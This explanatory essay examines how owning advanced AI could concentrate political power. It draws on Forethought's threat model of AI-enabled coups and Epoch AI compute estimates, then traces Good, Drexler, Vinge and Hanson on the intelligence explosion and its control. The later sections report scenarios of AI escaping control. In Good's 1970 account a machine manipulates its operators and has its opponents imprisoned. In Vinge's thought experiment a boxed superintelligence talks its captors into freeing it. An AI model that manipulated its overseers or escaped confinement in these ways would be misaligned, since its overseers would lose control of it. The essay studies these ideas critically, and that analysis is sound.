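# Intelligence as an industrial input: how ownership of advanced AI could concentrate political power

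## What does it mean for intelligence to be an industrial input?

An industrial input is something that firms and governments buy or build in quantity and use to produce other things, such as steel or electricity. Every factory and ministry depends on human intelligence, but it has never quite fitted this description because it can't be bought or built separately from people. Artificial intelligence (AI), the technology of making computers do tasks that used to need a human mind, may change this. If machines can do most of the work of human minds, a company or a state can manufacture intelligence, own it and spend money to get more of it. Some writers argue that the owners could then gain more economic and political power than any employer or ruler has held before.

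Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that he foresees a future in which intelligence is a utility, like water or electricity, and "people buy it from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*).

### Land, labour, capital and the human mind

Economists traditionally sort what goes into production into three factors. Land means ground and natural resources, and its owners earn rent. Labour means human work, physical or mental, and workers earn wages for it. Capital means things people have made for use in production, such as machines, buildings and software, and its owners earn profit or interest. The factors differ in how far one person can accumulate them. A family can own a province or ten thousand looms, but since the abolition of slavery it cannot own ten thousand weavers, and even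 slave-owners faced escape, revolt and deliberately bad work.

Human intelligence is a form of labour, and it has been hard to concentrate. Each person takes about two decades to raise and educate. An employer can hire people's intelligence but cannot buy it. A firm may own an engineer's patents, for example, but the engineer can still leave for a competitor. People also tire, and they have wills of their own. Workers quit and strike, clerks leak documents, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases much of its argument on rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and a workforce to produce, so some power stays spread through society under any form of government.

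### Intelligence that runs on chips

A current AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters or "weights") that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers, using enormous amounts of data, until the model performs well. Running the model means using the finished numbers to produce outputs. Both take compute, the processing capacity of chips, which analysts often measure in units of one widely used chip, the H100 made by the American firm Nvidia. Developers do not necessarily own the chips they use, so *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes use from ownership.

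Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most of them are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights (the trained parameters) secret and sell access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

A trained model is a file, which explains most of the differences between it and a human worker. Its owner can copy it in moments and run the copies in many places at once, day and night. A developer can therefore afford to spend a fortune training one model, because every copy has the same abilities, whereas each person has to be taught separately. *AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts AI, which increasingly replaces human thinking, with earlier machines, which mainly replaced physical effort and made human thinking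 more useful.

Economists have begun to model this factor separately. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds "artificial labour" to human labour and physical capital. Artificial labour performs tasks that would otherwise need workers, but someone can reproduce, accumulate and own it, as with capital. The political argument depends on this combination, because work that millions of separate people used to sell becomes part of somebody's property.

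The supply can also grow faster than any human population could. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Better software also lets each chip run more copies of a model. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combined a 2.5-fold annual rise in the compute available for running models with a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, and concluded that the "AI population" at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% annual growth in human research effort.

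The contrast with human workers has limits. The supply of machine intelligence still depends on memory chips, electricity and the construction of data centres. Easy copying can also hurt the owner, since a theft or a rival's free release can give many people similar model weights. But chips can't be copied like weights, so owning intelligence on a large scale requires both. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and Forethought expects pressure to make government and military systems put the law above a leader's orders. Even so, whoever trains a model has a large say in what it will refuse, a kind of influence no employer has had over a worker's conscience.

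### How many workers could one project run?

Forethought estimated in 2025 that by 2030 a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent AI. A copy running nonstop would work 8,760 hours a year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 hours of the average American worker. The copies could therefore supply as much labour as about 5 to 50 billion people, compared with a world population of about 8 billion.

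Forethought estimates how many human-equivalent AIs a project could run by dividing the computation the project can perform each second by the computation each AI needs each second. It assumes that AI would be as efficient as the human brain, which is estimated to perform between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ elementary operations per second. Running ten billion copies at the low estimate would take 10²³ operations per second. At the high estimate, the same total would support only one million copies.

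| Operations per second needed by one copy | Copies the project can run | Human workers matched, at five times the hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The estimate of 1 to 10 billion copies occupies the top two rows. If AI turns out to be 100 times less efficient than that, each figure drops two rows, to between 10 and 100 million copies and the labour of 50 to 500 million people. A factor of 100 is within the published range of uncertainty about the brain itself, and Forethought's own text gives a wider range than its headline figure, from 5 million workers to 50 billion. The political point depends less on the exact number. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, so even 50 million tireless workers under one management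 would be something new.

The hardware assumption is bold but roughly in line with the trend. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, so the project would need the equivalent of 100 million of them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put OpenAI's total in autumn 2025 at about 1.1 million. If the company's fleet grew only as fast as worldwide capacity has, it would reach 100 million in about four years. But worldwide capacity may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the buildout from there would take dramatic economic changes.

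Brain comparisons can also understate how much work AI can do. For OpenAI's 2025 hardware, Epoch AI instead counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then estimated how many tokens correspond to a day of human work, based partly on the speed of human thought and partly on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour. This gave about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computation by a brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second gives only about 100,000. So a model may need far less computation than a brain for the tasks it can do. But the 7 million digital workers could not have filled 7 million jobs, because jobs also include tasks the model can't do.

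Newer hardware figures allow an estimate for a nearer date. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the specialised memory that limits chip production to estimate how many agents (models that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) the resulting chips could run. Chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with today's frontier models, or billions with efficient open models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That is easily enough to work more hours than all American knowledge workers do. These are worldwide totals, so a single project running a billion human-equivalent copies in 2030 looks plausible only if capable models keep getting much cheaper to run. The same Epoch AI page reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.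 At that rate, a hundredfold shortfall in efficiency would delay the forecast outcome by about two years.

None of these calculations measures output. A billion copies of one model all have the same blind spots, and someone has to find useful work for them.

### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about who owns machine intelligence runs as follows.

1. Companies and states can manufacture intelligence.
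2. Manufactured intelligence can replace most human work.
3. Few will own it.
4. People hold political power partly because those in charge need them.
5. The few owners could therefore gain power, and keep it.

The claim that intelligence can be manufactured has the strongest support, since companies already produce and sell machine intelligence in bulk. Whether it can replace human workers is much less certain. The financial incentive is clear: Epoch AI estimated that debugging work worth $50 to $100 of a software engineer's time cost $1 to $10 when GPT-5 could do it. In an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, also summarised in *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the institute gave six models some of its staff's real tasks in November 2026,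 none met its standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the institute's index of general capability. Much human work is also physical, and replacing it would take far better robots than today's.

The claim that few will own advanced AI is a prediction about markets and law. Open models lag closed ones by only four months, which is an obvious reason to doubt it. However, releasing a model's weights gives more people the file without changing who owns the chips needed to run it.

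The most philosophical of the premises is that people's power depends partly on their being useful, and the word "partly" is important. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people: they bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. Automation directly removes the first reason, but not necessarily the second. Pensioners in rich democracies produce little for the market, yet governments still court them because they vote. The argument's conclusion therefore follows only if votes and threats would also lose their force, or if they depend on economic usefulness more than they seem to.

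### Gradual and sudden routes to power

Drago and Laine describe how ordinary cost-cutting could gradually shift power to the owners of AI, without anyone breaking the law or seeking power over others. Firms replace staff with machines because the machines cost less. People then get less of their income from wages, and strikes stop hurting firms. Governments draw more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, which weakens their reasons to pay for schools or hospitals. Drago and Laine compare the position of such governments with that of oil states.

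Power could concentrate suddenly if a small group seized control of a state and relied on AI for the fighting, planning and administration that used to require thousands of willing supporters. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try this.

A seizure of power could happen earlier than the slow loss of bargaining power, because machines would have to replace only the people whose refusal can stop a coup, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, rather than most human work. The slow loss could also make a seizure easier. A general strike is a classic way to resist a coup, but it works badly in an economy that no longer depends on the strikers' labour.

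The potential owners of advanced AI control different things. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the weights. Chip makers have the means of producing the hardware, and cloud companies have data centres from which they rent out computing. *The Intelligence Curse* also includes the firms that supply robots and electricity. States have armies, courts and the territory on which the data centres stand. A developer that rents its chips can lose access to them, and a cloud company without its own frontier model needs to run another company's. A government that owns neither the weights nor the chips may still be able to give orders to the companies that do.

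## What did I. J. Good argue, and who did he think should control the machine?

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than the companies now competing to build them. Its best-known author is Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked on German codes during the Second World War with Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Good returned to the idea at least five times between 1951 and 1970. Later writers mostly quote one paragraph from 1965 and overlook a 1962 essay in which he said the United Nations should control the machine.

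### From von Neumann to an IBM lecture

Two people had made similar arguments before Good. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design early computers, argued in 1949 that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes his view that above that level, each machine can build a more complex one, and the process "can become explosive". Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. He said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control".

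Good dated his own version to the same year, 1951. The notes to his *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) cite a remark he made that year in a statistics journal, in a review of a book by D. R. Hartree. They also define "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". So these early texts describe an explosion of scientific progress, and Good did not write of an explosion of intelligence itself until 1965.

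Good first stated his argument in full at the end of a lecture at IBM in December 1958, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which was mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He argued that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could set it to designing a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

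In the lecture, Good also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and so would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. He thought such a brain would not be much use until it was close to a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore favoured simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. At this stage he expected many machines and did not discuss who would hold them.

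### One oracle under the United Nations

By 1962 Good wanted only one machine. His essay of that year begins with how to build it. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, the same builders could probably match a human baby, and with a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

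The political argument follows from the technical observation that machines could exchange information fast enough to act as a single machine, whereas human committees rely on speech, which is slow. Good supposed that the machines would arrange themselves in a hierarchy and work out their own method of communication. Once the links were close enough, he thought, whether they counted as one machine or many would be "a matter of definition". Even the cheap robots that did the physical work would probably have their "brains" in the main machines, although they would take their orders from people.

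Good thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. In the more likely case that America and Russia each built one first, he wrote, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this "a possible route to world government".

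The tone is playful, but the passage contains two quite different proposals. In the first, governments agree to put the machine under an international body. In the second, two machines merge on their own initiative, and the governments that built them find out afterwards. In that case no one has given the United Nations control, and Good doesn't say who would give the merged machine its orders. He also gives no reason to expect a merger. Each superpower would presumably have built its machine to serve its own side, and two very intelligent machines with opposed aims might understand their conflict better than their builders did.

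Even the first proposal addresses only the danger of war between machines. A single machine would still give all its advantages to whoever directs the United Nations. In practice, control would have depended on bargaining among governments, five of which could veto Security Council decisions. Good did not ask what would restrain those governments. Later advocates of a single international AI project have had to face the same question.

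Good expected the efficiency of the robots to cause unemployment, and the defeat of disease to cause overpopulation. He thought the machines would have to offer political and economic suggestions "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence", and that people would accept the advice if it was sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He did not propose who should receive the income. In the next essay in the same book, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge argued that unemployment is a harder job than most, so society should pay people enough for it that they would give up half their pay to have a job.

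Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, 20 years after the IBM lecture. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but said that if there was one, the best hope of an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses.

### The argument of 1965

Good's famous paragraph comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about how brains store meaning and recall facts. The paragraph reads:

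1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

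The third step follows from the first two almost by definition, but Good compares the machine with any one person, and no one person designs a computer. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be slower than an industry that employs a hundred thousand of them. Its owner could try to close that gap by running many copies, or one very large machine, and the outcome would then depend on how much hardware the owner has.

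Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, points out that writers who quote the paragraph usually drop the proviso at the end, which changes the meaning considerably. The proviso limits only the claim about the last invention. In Good's argument, the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile. The proviso also requires people to rely on the machine's advice about controlling it before they know how to control it. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. The proviso also leaves open who "us" is, which is a political question. If the machine explains the method only to the government or company that built it, the proviso is satisfied but everyone else is no safer.

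Some of Good's technical guesses were more accurate than others. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would work in parallel and learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of today's systems. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, and that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

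### What the explosion needs

When Good wrote "unquestionably", he relied on several assumptions that the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers uses AI for machine intelligence at the human level, AI+ for anything beyond that level and AI++ for intelligence far beyond it. His version has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. All three hold only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to design other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years, so Chalmers claims much less than Good did.

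Good's argument starts with a machine already beyond the human level, so the first two premises need separate support. He supported the second with an argument about cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. Whether it would depends on how the builders reached the human level. Good had noted in 1959 that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Such engineers might not know how to improve the copy. In 1962 he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become unbalanced, as firms and countries can grow too large, though he preferred other explanations for why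 people are not more intelligent.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Machines could keep improving without ever becoming much better than the best human designer. Suppose that designer scores 100 on some scale of ability, the first machine scores 110, and each later machine gains half as many points as the one before: 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. Every machine improves on the last, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink in this way. Chalmers therefore discusses a further assumption, that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure whether research works this way.

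Chalmers also distinguishes the growth of intelligence from a "speed explosion". If processors double in speed every two years while humans design them, and machines running on those processors then take over the design, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, but the example shows how progress could become very fast even if no machine had better ideas than a human would.

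The obstacles that could stop the series of machines matter most for the question of control. A war, a legal ban, or an owner satisfied with the machine he had could each stop it. Good considered only one obstacle, a machine that refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He proposed letting it improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. Somebody would have to supply that equipment, so people could still stop the explosion as long as they controlled the supply.

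### A million Keyneses

The 1965 paper also puts a monetary value on the machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", which is a million times as much, or £100 quadrillion. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

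Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, before seeing the machine work. Given the value he put on the machine, a millikeynes would be well spent even if the chance of success were only one in a billion. But this calculation assumes that the machine would be beneficial. If it could do as much harm as good, its cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the good outcome is more likely than the bad one.

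Good was badly wrong about how much people would spend on AI. In today's money, $100 billion in 1964 is roughly $1 trillion, about what the world spends on AI infrastructure every year. He was thinking of "the donation of large grants", and donors have less reason than investors to risk such sums.

### Survival and extinction

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good explains this only in passing, saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it caused itself. Barrat places the sentence against the background of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. The timing fits, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Barrat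 also infers a plausible link to Bletchley Park, where early computing machines had helped to defeat Germany.

If humanity is likely to destroy itself while it relies on its own judgement, every year without the machine is dangerous, which would explain the word "early". But the same reasoning gives each superpower a respectable motive to hurry, and a race leaves little time to find out whether the machine is docile.

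Good later came to a similar view. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good says that he wrote his opening sentence "during the Cold War" and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that "we are lemmings".

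Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is a little too strong. Good had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes in 1959, and his 1965 calculations allowed for a negative value. He changed his mind about which outcome to expect. His reason was rivalry between states, which the single oracle of 1962 was supposed to end.

### Operators, politicians and owners

Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. It also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

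In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good argued that people could not simply switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must watch the machines' motivation "just as we should with politicians".

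In this story the machine does the scheming, but a human ruler with a docile machine could take all the same steps. The ruler could install loyal staff, replace them with robots, and begin the arrests once nobody was left whose refusal would matter. Good treated docility as the condition for safety, but a would-be dictator would also want a docile machine, because one that did exactly as it was told would make these steps easier.

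Good cared about inequality. In the same paper he gave a value of zero to a world in which machines that were not conscious had replaced humanity. He ranked it above societies "where most people have lived in misery and degradation" while a few lived in luxury, which he thought had negative value. Yet his scenarios of 1959, 1962 and 1965 never put a private owner in charge of the machine, although he was at a large company's research laboratory when he first described the explosion. A megakeynes is a value to the world, but an owner who kept only a millionth of it would still have had £100 billion, several times Britain's annual output at the time.

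Good had even less to say about what the controller might want. He wrote of serving "human beings" and of machines "properly 'motivated'", as if everyone would agree on what those phrases meant. In 1982 he conceded that philosophers had not settled these questions in 2,500 years. He suggested, in a passage that lukeprog also quotes, that one approach might be to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it. The people in control would still have to choose to ask, and to act on the answer even if the machine told them to give up their position.

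## What did Drexler and Vinge add about states, elites and competition?

Good wrote far more about what an ultraintelligent machine could do than about what a government might do with one. Two American writers took up the second question in the 1980s. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for popularising nanotechnology, asked what would happen to people once the state had no use for them. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, thought the machines would soon escape everyone's control, including the state's.

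### What states need people for

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mostly about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The best-known danger in Chapter 11 is that self-copying machines could accidentally overrun the living world, but Drexler also worried about deliberate use. He pointed out that even a ruthless police force has no use for a nuclear bomb, whereas assemblers and advanced AI could help a government infiltrate, take over and run a territory.

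Drexler compares states with dogs. People have kept and bred the dogs that pleased them, so dogs have evolved to please people. States have also evolved, by growing, splitting, copying one another and conquering, but the ones that survived were good at using people as soldiers, police and leaders. A state may also gain from pleasing its people, but its existence has never depended on that in the way a dog's has.

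Advanced technology would give such a state two new options. It could control people more completely, for example by using machines that understand speech to listen to everyone, a job that would otherwise take half the population. Or it could "simply discard people". Drexler argued that most people in most states work, will grow up to work, or are raising future workers, and that most of the work consists of making, moving or growing things. Assemblers could do that work, and AI could replace the engineers, scientists, administrators and even the leaders, so a state could in principle prosper with no people at all.

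Drexler thought the consequences of a state no longer needing people depend on whether the state exists to serve the people or the people exist to serve the state. Democracies roughly fit the first description. If a democratic government stops needing people, it only stops needing them as officials and taxpayers, and some of the results might be welcome. States of the second kind have kept their people alive because their power depended on the people's labour, and because mass murder was expensive and hard to organise. Despite both restraints, totalitarian states killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century. Drexler feared that without these restraints such states might eliminate people wholesale, and he concluded that the world cannot afford to let an oppressive state take the lead in these technologies.

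His account of how states evolve is more worrying than this conclusion. If states have survived by using people, competition should also change democracies once people are no longer useful. A government that keeps paying for its citizens' schools and pensions bears a cost that a harsher rival avoids. Assemblers might make that cost trivial, but that doesn't explain why a government would keep paying it. Drexler also doesn't settle how much democracies serve their people because elections force them to, and how much because they need taxes and soldiers. The argument about an "intelligence curse" starts from that uncertainty.

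His rule about who must not lead is meant to prevent a tyranny, but it also gives nearly every government a reason to hurry, because each can describe its main rival as oppressive.

### A wall across the future

Vinge's first published piece on the subject appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He said this already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about the distant future impossible.

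Ten years later he turned the idea into an essay, which exists in several wordings. The text he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
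- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human brain itself.

Vinge did not discuss who would own the result, but ownership differs between the routes. A company or a government could own the computer, whereas nobody owns the whole of a worldwide network, and an improved brain belongs to the person who has it.

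Vinge argued that any of the four routes to superhuman intelligence would start a runaway. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in creating more intelligent machines. Vinge thought the change might happen "in the blink of an eye". He wrote that people would have to throw away their old models of the world, and he could offer only analogies for what would come a month or even a day later.

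Vinge was more definite about the date. The writer Charles Platt had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for 30 years, so Vinge committed himself to a range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day could be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that there might then be no singularity, and that hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Hardware did not stop improving then, and four years of his range remain.

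### A shrinking elite and a futile ban

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work before the singularity, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He thought the lasting technological unemployment that economists and others had often predicted would finally arrive. He described this as a warning sign of the singularity. The elite would not keep its position for long, because it would consist only of people whose work machines could not yet do.

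Vinge thought governments could not prevent this, even if they all understood the danger and were terrified of it. He argued that all advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument fits badly with Vinge's belief that nobody would be able to control a superhuman machine, since a country gains by breaking a ban only if it can use what it builds. So either the builders misjudge the danger, or each smaller advance is so profitable that they never reach an obvious place to stop. The second explanation is closer to the essay. The first appears in a scenario Vinge sketched in 1998, in which two states run military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and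 better technology, the race comes down to its final hours, and both sides take very big risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction.

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for using computers to make people more capable, would be a safer route. He thought it was probably easier than building an AI from nothing. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. But one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In the version called *Technological Singularity*, Vinge leaves out the reviewer and makes the claim himself.

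In both versions, Vinge explains this by saying that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be much kinder than a human with those instincts and amplified intelligence. On this view, a few people with superhuman abilities could be more dangerous than a machine with the same abilities, contrary to the usual assumption that AI is safer with a human in charge.

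One of Vinge's amplification projects was software to help teams work together. He added that in political meetings, such automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". He was more hopeful about ordinary people in his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where he said that people with hope, information and communication soon start to behave with "wisdom exceeding the elites", and that the internet encourages this even if no singularity follows.

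### Why the machine would be nobody's tool

Vinge did not share Good's hope that the machine would be docile. In the symposium text, he wrote that people could not use it as a tool, any more than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as tools. If he was right, owning the machine would not give anyone lasting power.

Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman machines, or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the captors' time. The captors could ignore all advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner. Vinge called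 a mind like the prisoner's, which is human but faster, "weak superhumanity". He expected strong superhumanity to differ from people as people differ from dogs, and a dog that thought for a thousand years might still have no human insight.

Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind.

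The comparison with rabbits overlooks that engineers have a lot of influence over what a machine is built to pursue, whereas rabbits did not design people. Vinge saw the attraction of a "willing slave" a thousand times as capable as its master, and he dismissed it only because of competition. His case therefore depends on how much ability a developer must give up to make a machine obedient, which he did not estimate. If the loss is small, the owner of the best machine can have both power and control, but if it is large, careful developers fall behind and the winner of the race is the one least able to control what it has built.

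### Hanson's criticism and Vinge's replies

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list. Drexler and Good were invited but did not comment.

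Hanson began his own comment by arguing against runaway self-improvement. He wrote that people tend to imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes himself 1% smarter, and to assume that the task never gets harder. If the first improvement takes a year, the second takes slightly less because the engineer now works 1% faster, and infinitely many improvements take only 101 years in total. But if each improvement is also 1% harder than the last, every one takes a full year, so the engineer gains a steady 1% a year and there is no explosion.

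Hanson thought improvements usually do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose greatly but steadily during the twentieth century. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because the design problems had also become harder. He also argued that faster thinking cuts the cost of some kinds of production once, which raises world output in a single jump but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

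These examples show that more intelligence does not automatically mean faster progress. They are weaker evidence about machines that can do all of the research, because in every example people still did an essential part of the work at human speed. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, suggested that computers might so far have been too weak to affect growth, and that this could change once their total problem-solving power was thousands or millions of times that of humanity.

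Hanson also disputed the claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. Vinge had told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview excerpted by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and he liked to compare people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, while people can and have sciences of mind and economics to help them. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, and he complained that calling it "unknowable" had discouraged many clever people from thinking about it.

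Vinge conceded much of this. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He now claimed that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, and he accepted that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, declared himself mostly satisfied and turned to their remaining dispute, over the speed of the transition. Vinge thought a slow transition would be much safer and hoped for one, but he still expected a very fast one because machines can run simulations faster than brains can.

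The concession matters for politics because arguments like Drexler's about what states need are worth making if the future is merely hard to predict. If nothing beyond the singularity were knowable, it would be pointless to ask who will hold power after it or to design institutions that might still work.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that any group that shot ahead of humanity would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge replied that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need the "stay-behinds". This applies Drexler's point about self-sufficient states to the machines. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, doubted that any technology would give its first owner unlimited power, since rivals and early prototypes would already exist. America's early lead in nuclear weapons had not let it stop other countries from building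 them. Vinge answered that new technology would be easy to install and would spread quickly, but he also imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block".

### Owners or machines

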